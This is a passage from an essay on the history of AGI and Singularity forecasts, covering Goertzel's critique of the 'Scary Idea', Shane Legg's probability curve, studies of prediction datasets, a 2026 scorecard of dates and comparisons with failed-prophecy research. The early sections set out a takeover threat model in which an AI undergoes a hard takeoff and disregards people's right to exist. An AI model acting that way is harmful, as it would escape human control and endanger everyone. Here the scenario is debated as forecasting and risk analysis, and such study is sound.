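Some readers of Goertzel's blog hoped he would never get funding to build AGI. One commenter on his post about funding was glad he lacked it, because nobody had worked out how to make such a system friendly. Another argued that people had to get AGI exactly right the first time or lose the future. This second commenter believed that experiments couldn't settle what goal a friendly AI should have, and didn't trust every developer with a nearly finished AGI to leave it switched off.

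Goertzel replied on 29 October. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the idea as the claim that working towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it in the institute's writing, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
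- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was reasonably plausible. He doubted that values are fragile, since they have changed over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected machines to approach that level fairly gradually. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to go well if the machine seemed friendly but nobody had proved it.

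He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He preferred to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. With much more knowledge, people could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect them from other dangerous technologies.

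Goertzel's criticism of provable safety has held up, since nobody has yet produced a provably safe design for a general AI. He was also right that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But that wasn't enough to justify going ahead, because someone with no strong sense of the probability can't assume it is low, and a moderate chance of killing everyone would be reason enough to stop. One reader noted that Goertzel accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and asked why he found it strange that his project alarmed them.

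Another reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The main difficulty is writing roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and most programmers underestimate it. Goertzel's observation that values change over time doesn't resolve this difficulty. He came closer to an answer when he proposed teaching values to an AGI by living with it, though he admitted that this wasn't guaranteed to work.

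Goertzel also argued that delaying AGI would do harm. People die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and he suspected that humans couldn't manage nanotechnology and other dangerous inventions without its help. In 1999 Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for hurrying, but he later gave it up. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, opened a public exchange with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), by listing points on which they agreed. One was that humanity was on a risky course in general, so they disagreed mainly about whether building AGI soon would make humanity safer.

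### Legg's probability curve

Since 1999, Legg had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In December 2009, he replaced that single year with a probability distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave about 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

The likeliest year and the average differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI could not arrive much earlier than he expected, since the year was already 2009, but it could arrive decades later. The late years raise the average without changing which year is likeliest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2025, 30% in 2027 and 30% in 2033. The likeliest year is 2025, but the average is

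0.4 × 2025 + 0.3 × 2027 + 0.3 × 2033 = 2028.

Legg gave the same explanation for his own figures. When he wrote his beliefs down systematically, the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average, but he hadn't become more pessimistic.

He later specified the shape as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If we count from the start of 2010, the likeliest wait was 15 years and the average wait 18. For a log-normal curve with centre μ and spread σ,

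likeliest wait = e^(μ − σ²) = 15 and average wait = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18.

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and the median wait, e^μ, is about 17 years. Under Legg's curve, AGI had an even chance of arriving by about the end of 2026. The narrowest range containing 90% of the curve is 2018 to 2037, almost exactly the range he published, so his figures are consistent with one another.

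A distribution is easy to misquote, however. That same month, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported the whole range but gave only "2025!" in its headline.

### What Legg's curve rested on

Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passed that speed in 2022. He thought computing power was no longer the main obstacle to AGI, which now depended on finding the right algorithms.

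Legg looked to the brain for those. Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how it learns from rewards, and that its method resembled one computer scientists used. They knew much less about the cortex. Legg guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would develop models good enough to do its job, and the first candidates he named were deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network. The methods on his list mostly didn't last, but he was right to expect progress from layered networks that learn for themselves.

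Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, challenged Legg's 90% range in the comments. Shulman thought most people with comparable knowledge would give different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one who strongly disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him. He admitted there was probably a selection bias in whom he asked. This weakened his answer, because people who choose to work on AGI are likely to be the ones who expect it soon.

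### An early date and an early warning

Legg kept his predicted date while taking the danger seriously, and the institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. On Halloween 2009, he spoke to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) described Legg's last slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In its scenario, many groups are building brain-like AGI by the early 2020s. Some get promising results and gain access to the fastest supercomputers, where their programs might suddenly become superintelligent. Meanwhile, the people working on Friendly AI don't expect to be ready in time.

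Much of this happened, although the sudden jump to superintelligence did not follow in those years.

In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely it was to cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said the chance might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Yet he didn't think safety had to come first. People couldn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected a purely abstract study of its safety to be very shaky.

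Before he founded DeepMind, Legg suggested that the institute should stop betting on one provably safe design and act as an investor in several AGI teams. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making the most successful design safe. This plan doesn't rely on AGI turning out well, as Goertzel does, but it works only if someone notices in time that a team is getting close and can slow it down.

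### Fifty per cent by 2028

In the 2011 interview, Legg also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. This forecast is much less certain than his curve, though the two are usually treated as the same prediction. He left 10% for the years after 2050 in the interview, compared with less than 1% in the curve. That December he said he was keeping his prediction, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, as long as nothing like a nuclear war happened.

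At the same time he made a prediction that people could check sooner. Within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI", a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had systems with each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. The nearest match came in 2022 with Gato, a single DeepMind network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, but didn't process sound. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, so by then he had some influence over whether his forecast came true.

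In 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50–50 chance of AGI by 2028, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. The curve reconstructed above gives a 49% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if it hasn't arrived by late 2023, so he could repeat his old figure without having learned anything new.

By December 2025 the same curve gives only about 34%, because more of the early years had passed. Legg still said 50%, so he must have become more optimistic or begun to predict something easier. Progress in AI since 2023 gave him good reason for optimism, but his wording had also changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his 50% was now for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as a new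 scientific theory, three to six years later. Superintelligence comes after full AGI on his scale.

Legg didn't define "roughly human level" in 2009, so it is unclear whether he has changed his date. If he meant the level of a typical person, which fits the phrase slightly better, he has kept 2028, as Kurzweil has kept 2029. If he meant everything people can do, his date has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

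### What an outsider can check

In his 2010 claim, Goertzel told a funder what to do, how much to pay and when to look for results. Legg's curve comes with no such plan, but it can lose credibility without anyone paying for an experiment. An outsider can wait and compare the curve with a rival's probabilities each year.

Both still need someone to decide what counts as AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. Goertzel leads the society, according to Info-Tech Research Group, and has his own approach to AGI to promote, but the complaint is fair. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. He may well be right, but sceptics would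 also deny it if AGI hadn't arrived, so their denials can't settle the matter.

If no machine has met Legg's definition by the end of 2037, how people judge him will depend on which of his forecasts they use. His curve puts only about a 7% probability on later years, while his interview implies between 10% and 50%.

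## What collections of predictions show, and how each date stands in late 2026

Goertzel, Legg and the others may not be typical, because people remember them partly for their bold dates. Several researchers have gathered larger collections of predictions and looked for patterns in them. The best-known claim from this work is that people expect the Singularity to arrive just in time to save their own lives.

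### Kelly's law

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this claim in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He took the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who had noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, she took people who had publicly predicted when this would be possible and plotted their predicted years against the years they would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, one of those colleagues, the two years matched for every person. Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

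Kelly and a researcher then collected all the predictions of the Singularity they could find, with the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the predictor would see the Singularity if he lived to 100. Kelly combined this with a similar remark by the journalist Joel Garreau and proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime.

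Half is still less than most, and Kelly's test is much easier to pass than Maes's because he raised the age from 70 to 100. Good, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all pass Kelly's test, since each gave a date before his own 100th birthday. Only Vinge comes close to passing Maes's. He turned 70 in 2014, three years before the middle of his window. Yudkowsky, who will turn 70 in 2049, expected the Singularity around 2008.

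Kelly also offered a more innocent explanation than fear of death. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they picture a future they might live to see.

His entries are unreliable. The 2004 he lists for Bostrom was a date for hardware, and the 2005 for Yudkowsky was the early end of a range. He lists 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also given an estimate of 5 to 500 years.

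Correcting the entries for Bostrom and Yudkowsky wouldn't weaken Kelly's law, since 2033 and 2020 also fall within their lifetimes. But the correction matters for counting failed predictions, because anyone who read the chart when Kelly published it in 2007 would have concluded that both men had already been wrong.

### Ninety-five dates

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, had much better data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) analyzes the 95 that gave a date for something like human-level AI.

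Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. If a prediction covered only superintelligence, or only a machine somewhat below human level, he used the date unchanged, because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

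These rules are reasonable for finding an average, but they can misrepresent individual predictions. They turn Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017 and the Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020 into 2012, though nobody had predicted either year. They would also count Bostrom's 2033 as a date for human-level AI, which he must have expected sooner.

Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but the dates clustered somewhat, with 34 of the 95 putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove him wrong during his career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, which seems right. Several writers in this history chose dates outside that range. When they first gave their best-known dates, Goertzel's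 was ten years away, Kurzweil's thirty and Bostrom's about thirty-five.

They also tested the idea that people expect AI at the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. This counts against Maes's version of the claim but doesn't refute Kelly's, because a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies Kelly's law even though the date falls well before their expected death.

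AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested both versions by measuring the correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI on their own eightieth birthday, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a sixty-year-old a wait of twenty, and the correlation would be −1. Under Kelly's looser law, it should also be clearly negative, since older people have fewer years left to choose from. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the actual correlation as −0.017, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times.

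That is strong evidence against the law for human-level AI. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that wishful thinking should affect predictions more when they are about things that could directly save the predictor's life. Maes had collected predictions about copying minds, and nobody has repeated her test with data that others can check.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that the 62 experts they studied gave almost the same spread of waiting times as the 33 non-experts. Armstrong and his co-authors repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

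The comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) discovered in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The numbers 62 and 33 matched a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model, a philosophical argument or something else. An AI researcher who showed his calculation therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, while Goertzel counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

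Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the people did. The table shows the share of each group's predictions that fell in two ranges.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| futurists | 47% | 20% |
| others | 13% | 50% |
| everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who were trying to build general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon, but the table doesn't show which.

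Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, but maintained that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. They disagree widely, many of their past dates have failed, and psychologists find that people rarely become good at a task without regular feedback. Someone who predicts AI for 2040 gets no feedback until then. These are good reasons to distrust any one expert's date, though they don't show that experts are no better than other people.

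Armstrong and Sotala had also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed put AI about as many years ahead as the rest did, and they thought the newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors. But a forecast of "twenty years" that was wrong when one person made it could be right when someone else makes it decades later. The median date in the whole collection was 2030, which looks quite sensible now.

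### One date per person

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, and added a few that were missing. It also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. A collection of public statements therefore makes the field look more optimistic than it is.

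Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, but this doesn't prove that believers keep postponing the date. If ten people in 1985 predict AI for 2010, and ten others in 2010 predict it for 2035, the average wait is 25 years both times, even though nobody has postponed anything. To see whether people revise their dates, we need several predictions from the same person, and AI Impacts had removed any that one person made less than ten years apart. That was sensible for counting opinions, but the same rule would remove nearly all of Yudkowsky's changes.

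The collections can also give different dates for the same person. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) gives 2021 as Yudkowsky's predicted date for a Singularity, the year in which he expected computers to match the brain, while Kelly dates Yudkowsky's prediction to 2005.

Some forecasters now keep the kind of record that these collections lack. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists one forecaster's median year for general AI, with a reason for each change. His median was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July after corrections to his model, and 2035 in November. Comparing only the first and last dates would show a three-year delay but miss the earlier move to 2031.

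### The dates so far

In the table below, a date has lapsed if it passed without the event the writer described. It is untested if it depended on something that never happened.

| Writer | Event | Date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | lapsed |
| Good | human-level AI | 1993, give or take ten years | lapsed |
| Moravec | human-level machine from a crash programme | 1988 | untested |
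| Moravec | humanlike performance from an affordable computer | 2028, later about 2040 | open |
| Vinge | greater-than-human intelligence | within thirty years of 1993 | lapsed |
| Vinge | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| Bostrom | hardware equal to a brain | 2004–2008 (low), 2015–2024 (high) | met in 2005 and 2018 |
| Bostrom | superintelligence | by 2033 | open |
| Yudkowsky | nanotechnology | by 2010, or 2020 at the latest | lapsed |
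| Yudkowsky | completed seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | target missed |
| Yudkowsky | superhuman AI built by the institute | 2005–2020 | lapsed |
| Kurzweil | human-level AI | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | the Singularity in his larger sense | 2045 | open |
| Goertzel | positive Singularity, if people really tried | 2016 | lapsed, by his own countdown |
| Goertzel | powerful AGI, with serious funding | 2020 | lapsed |
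| Goertzel | AGI toddler | 3 to 8 years after funding | untested |
| Goertzel | human-level AGI | 2027–2032 | open |
| Legg | human-level AGI | 2025, as a single year | lapsed |
| Legg | human-level AGI | 50% by 2028 | open |

Good's 1993 date comes from a 1970 essay, according to AI Impacts. In 1965 he had given only the end of the century. Goertzel could dispute the verdict on his 2020 date, because companies spent heavily on general AI before then but not on designs like his.

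The only predictions in the table that came true on time were about hardware. Every prediction of a thinking machine by a date before 2026 has either gone unfulfilled or not been tested.

### Where AI stands

The open dates are harder to score because AI has improved so much. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their examples of problems that need insight were the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody could sensibly predict when mathematicians would settle either one. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, produced with the help of AI.

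On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies supplied versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

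AI has also become much better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Just over a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

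None of this meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI may be close to that in parts of mathematics. But the freelance test compares AI with a competent professional rather than the best one, and Fable still fell short on almost six in ten projects. Bostrom's definition also includes general wisdom and social skills, for which nobody has a comparable test.

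Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold far more powerful models than they have released. Bostrom's prediction would still be correct if a superintelligence existed that nobody outside a company could use. However, Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A company with a superintelligence would presumably need less human help.

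### The four dates to watch

**Legg, 2028.** His likeliest year has passed, but this counts little against him, because his curve put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at only about 43%. He now gives a 50% chance to "minimal AGI", which only has to match a typical person. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without special knowledge, is a better test of this than the freelance projects, which most people couldn't do either. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether a machine has reached Legg's level may soon depend on whether judges allow such setups.

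**Kurzweil, 2029.** Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", which they considered clear enough to test as written. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. Because he wrote "by", he would also be right if a machine passed earlier. His newer standard is expertise in thousands of fields, and the freelance results suggest that AI still falls short of it.

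Kurzweil's general record gives only modest support for his 2029 prediction. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions in his 1999 book and found them surprisingly good, but his own grading was very inaccurate, so someone else should judge whether the 2029 prediction comes true.

**Vinge, 2030.** The Singularity has not happened by the standard in Vinge's 2010 talk, and 2030 is four years away. In that talk he described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is stricter than anything in his original forecast. The Singularity has arguably happened if a machine that is better than any mathematician at proving theorems counts as greater-than-human intelligence, but Vinge would probably have said it doesn't count. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence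 test, and he still thought the event lay ahead, so high scores were not enough for him.

**Bostrom, 2033.** If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2029, superintelligence would have to follow within four years to meet this date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under two years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten, so the chance of a gap under four years is between 25% and 50%. These estimates are for a machine that, given its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century of technological progress in a year. Bostrom's 1997 definition doesn't require this, so superintelligence as he defined it could come sooner.

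He will be hard to prove wrong, because if there is no superintelligence by the end of 2033, he can point out that he put the probability below 50%, and if there is one, he can point to the abstract.

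## Was the turn to AI risk a response to failed dates, and did it work?

One possible explanation for the Singularity Institute's turn to safety is borrowed from accounts of doomsday cults, in which believers save their faith by changing the prophecy after the promised day passes. On that account, Yudkowsky promised a superintelligence, failed to deliver one and began to warn about it instead. The idea comes from a famous but heavily criticized study of a flying-saucer group.

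### The flying-saucer study

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that aliens would rescue believers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that within hours of the failed prediction, Martin said God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Members who had turned reporters away now rang the newspapers.

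The psychologists put this down to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job because the world is about to end can't easily accept that it isn't. If he persuades other people, their agreement makes it easier for him to go on believing. Failure should therefore lead to more recruiting, but only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list:

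- Believers hold the prediction with deep conviction.
- They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
- The evidence that it failed is undeniable.
- Believers have support from one another.

Yudkowsky met the theory's conditions about conviction, commitment and support when he changed his mind, which he dates to late 2002. He had co-founded an institute to build superintelligence, and he had sympathisers on several mailing lists. But none of his dates for AI had passed, so he had no undeniable failure to explain away, and the theory doesn't cover his case at that time even if it is right.

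### What the researchers' notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, newly available in Festinger's papers. He concluded that the group recruited eagerly before the date of the predicted flood and quickly gave up the prophecy afterward.

The psychologists' argument depended on the group having recruited very little beforehand, because otherwise there was no increase to explain. Kelly found that the group had recruited throughout 1954. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October.

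The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The psychologists treated this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this as a sign of how hard the group was now recruiting.

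Riecken influenced the group he was observing. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and believed he had a special spiritual role. On the night the aliens failed to come, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Martin despaired. Riecken then came back and announced that all his doubts were gone, and she started writing the message about the light. So the explanation that made the study famous came only after a researcher had shaken the group's confidence and then restored it.

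The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prediction or the message.

Kelly's evidence is strong on the recruiting and on Riecken's interference, but weaker on how fast belief ended. He accepts that for several days members acted as if they still believed, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted. Martin's later silence shows that she stopped promoting the prophecy, but she could have been embarrassed by it and still privately believed it.

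Martin and the Laugheads also kept their belief in aliens and psychic messages. Kelly, with good reason, doesn't count this as faith surviving failure. Festinger and his colleagues thought events had refuted the Millerites, a Christian movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, but they didn't suggest that the Millerites should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, a missed target of 2010 counts against what Yudkowsky believed about 2010, but it is much weaker evidence about whether machines will ever improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.

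### How groups respond to failure

Other researchers looked for the burst of recruiting and mostly didn't find it. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed dates reduced recruiting. But these results may not refute the theory either. *Difficulties in Replicating the Proselyting Effect in Doomsday Groups* calls it "a prophecy which cannot fail" in its abstract, which says the theory's conditions are so numerous and loosely defined that a group is unlikely to meet them all, so a defender can always point to one that wasn't met.

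In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed twelve other groups whose prophecies had failed, and judged that eleven had survived. Some started recruiting, some continued, some recruited less and some didn't recruit at all. He thought a group's chances of survival depended on factors such as decisive leadership, mutual support and how vague the prophecy had been. His account is more flexible than Festinger's, and it implies that groups normally survive a failed date.

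Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, also disputes this. He argues that the most common result of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that researchers have missed this because groups that no longer exist are hard to study. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 80 dissolve within a year. A researcher who arrives ten years later can visit only the other 20, and may conclude that groups survive failed prophecies. Kelly also found errors in the existing counts. For example, Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor, but according to his own source it no longer existed.

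The same bias affects any history of the Singularity Institute, which people study partly because it lasted. Few people remember the AI projects that made equally large promises and shut down.

Kelly also found that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than if they relied on one person's revelations. Moravec and Bostrom based their dates largely on computer speeds that anyone could look up. Computers were getting faster, and that alone could easily let the general idea outlast a missed date.

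Balch and colleagues followed a Baha'i sect in Montana whose leaders set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. The leaders, Leland Jensen and Neal Chase, behaved much as Festinger would have expected, and sent out more press releases after each failure. Ordinary members mostly learned to shrug off the predictions and get on with their lives while remaining in the sect.

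The predictions changed as well. Members built fallout shelters and filled them with food before the first date, but they no longer had the shelters by the second, in 1986. In the 1990s Chase predicted smaller disasters that would lead up to the end, and from 1993 the leaders began to hedge before a date arrived. Yudkowsky and the institute hedged before they had missed any dates of their own, so they can't have learned to do it from missing them. He called 2010 a target in January 2000, and in 2001 the institute called its range of 2005 to 2020 only a guess.

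Jensen and Chase used at least seven kinds of excuse, and some resemble what writers on AI have said. They said that they had miscalculated, much as Moravec revised his estimate of the brain upwards. They also said that they had a duty to warn people even though the date was uncertain, and MIRI similarly argues that governments must act before anybody knows the date. Whether a forecaster ever admits to having been wrong is more revealing than these similarities, because many forecasts really do fail through miscalculation and a warning can be justified without a date. After two failed predictions about New York, Chase announced that they hadn't made a mistake, "not even a teeny eeny one!" Yudkowsky, by contrast, has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

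### Is it a religion?

Several scholars think belief in a coming superintelligence is religious in form, with or without dates. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books about AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. In the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, our bodies limit how fast we learn and eventually die, a virtual world replaces this one, and people copy their minds into machines to live in it for ever.

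In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) added that Moravec and Kurzweil treat the change as inevitable, much as ancient writers treated God's plan. Both expect future computers to bring back the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest".

These parallels are real, and they fit the young Yudkowsky at least as well. In 1997 he wanted a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life, and would have accepted its judgement if it had killed everyone. The parallels fit him less well after the turn, because he gave up a central part of his early faith, if it was one. He no longer thought a good outcome was assured, and no longer trusted a superintelligence to know and do what was right simply because it was intelligent.

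Whether he left the religion depends on how broadly a scholar defines it. CDAMM's reference entry *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* applies the term "technological millenarianism" to the belief that technology will bring either a new golden age or the destruction of humanity. Under that definition, someone can change his mind about whether superintelligence will save us or kill us and remain a millenarian.

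The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue more broadly that much of the motive for building general AI comes from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the movement behind it uses the language of "safety" to escape accountability. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes that people will merge with technology and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they examine how general AI became a dominant goal of the field. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

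Torres applies the argument to the split between those who warn about AI and those who want to build it faster. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* imagines a Silicon Valley party where people disagree about whether to pause AI development and whether machines should share human values, but all hope that some kind of superintelligent successor to humanity will spread through the universe. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the split a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival beliefs about the end of the world within a single faith.

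Torres has a point about the institute. In 2004 it wanted both to protect the Singularity and to accelerate it, and in 2013 it still listed building a superintelligence among its possible tasks, so its hope for superintelligence survived the turn to AI risk. But the two sides disagree about what people should do now, which is the most important disagreement for anyone who doesn't share that hope.

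Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that it groups together people who expect very different things. According to Brennan, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, expects it to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. Brennan admits some overlap between the camps and compares them to Lutherans who hate other kinds of Lutherans most of all.

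A more basic problem with the religious reading is that a claim can have the form of a prophecy and still be true. Suppose astronomers announced that an asteroid would hit the Earth in twenty years unless everyone worked together to deflect it. Their announcement would include a day of doom, a small group who saw it coming and a hope of salvation. Comparing it with the Book of Revelation wouldn't show whether it was true, so people would have to check the asteroid's orbit. Geraci doesn't claim otherwise, since he thinks these beliefs matter for public life whether or not they are plausible.

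The resemblance is still a good reason to check for wishful thinking. When AI Impacts checked, it found almost no connection between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for human-level AI.

Defenders can also point out that outsiders could dispute these writers' arguments about AI using shared evidence, as Hanson did with Vinge's and Moravec's. Some of the writers also published retractions, which Chase did not do, although a retraction doesn't show that the new view is correct. Both points count for more than the fact that the writers gave arguments, because Jensen's followers also had elaborate "proofs" from scripture and the pyramids, and their sect encouraged reading and research.

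### Two explanations of the turn

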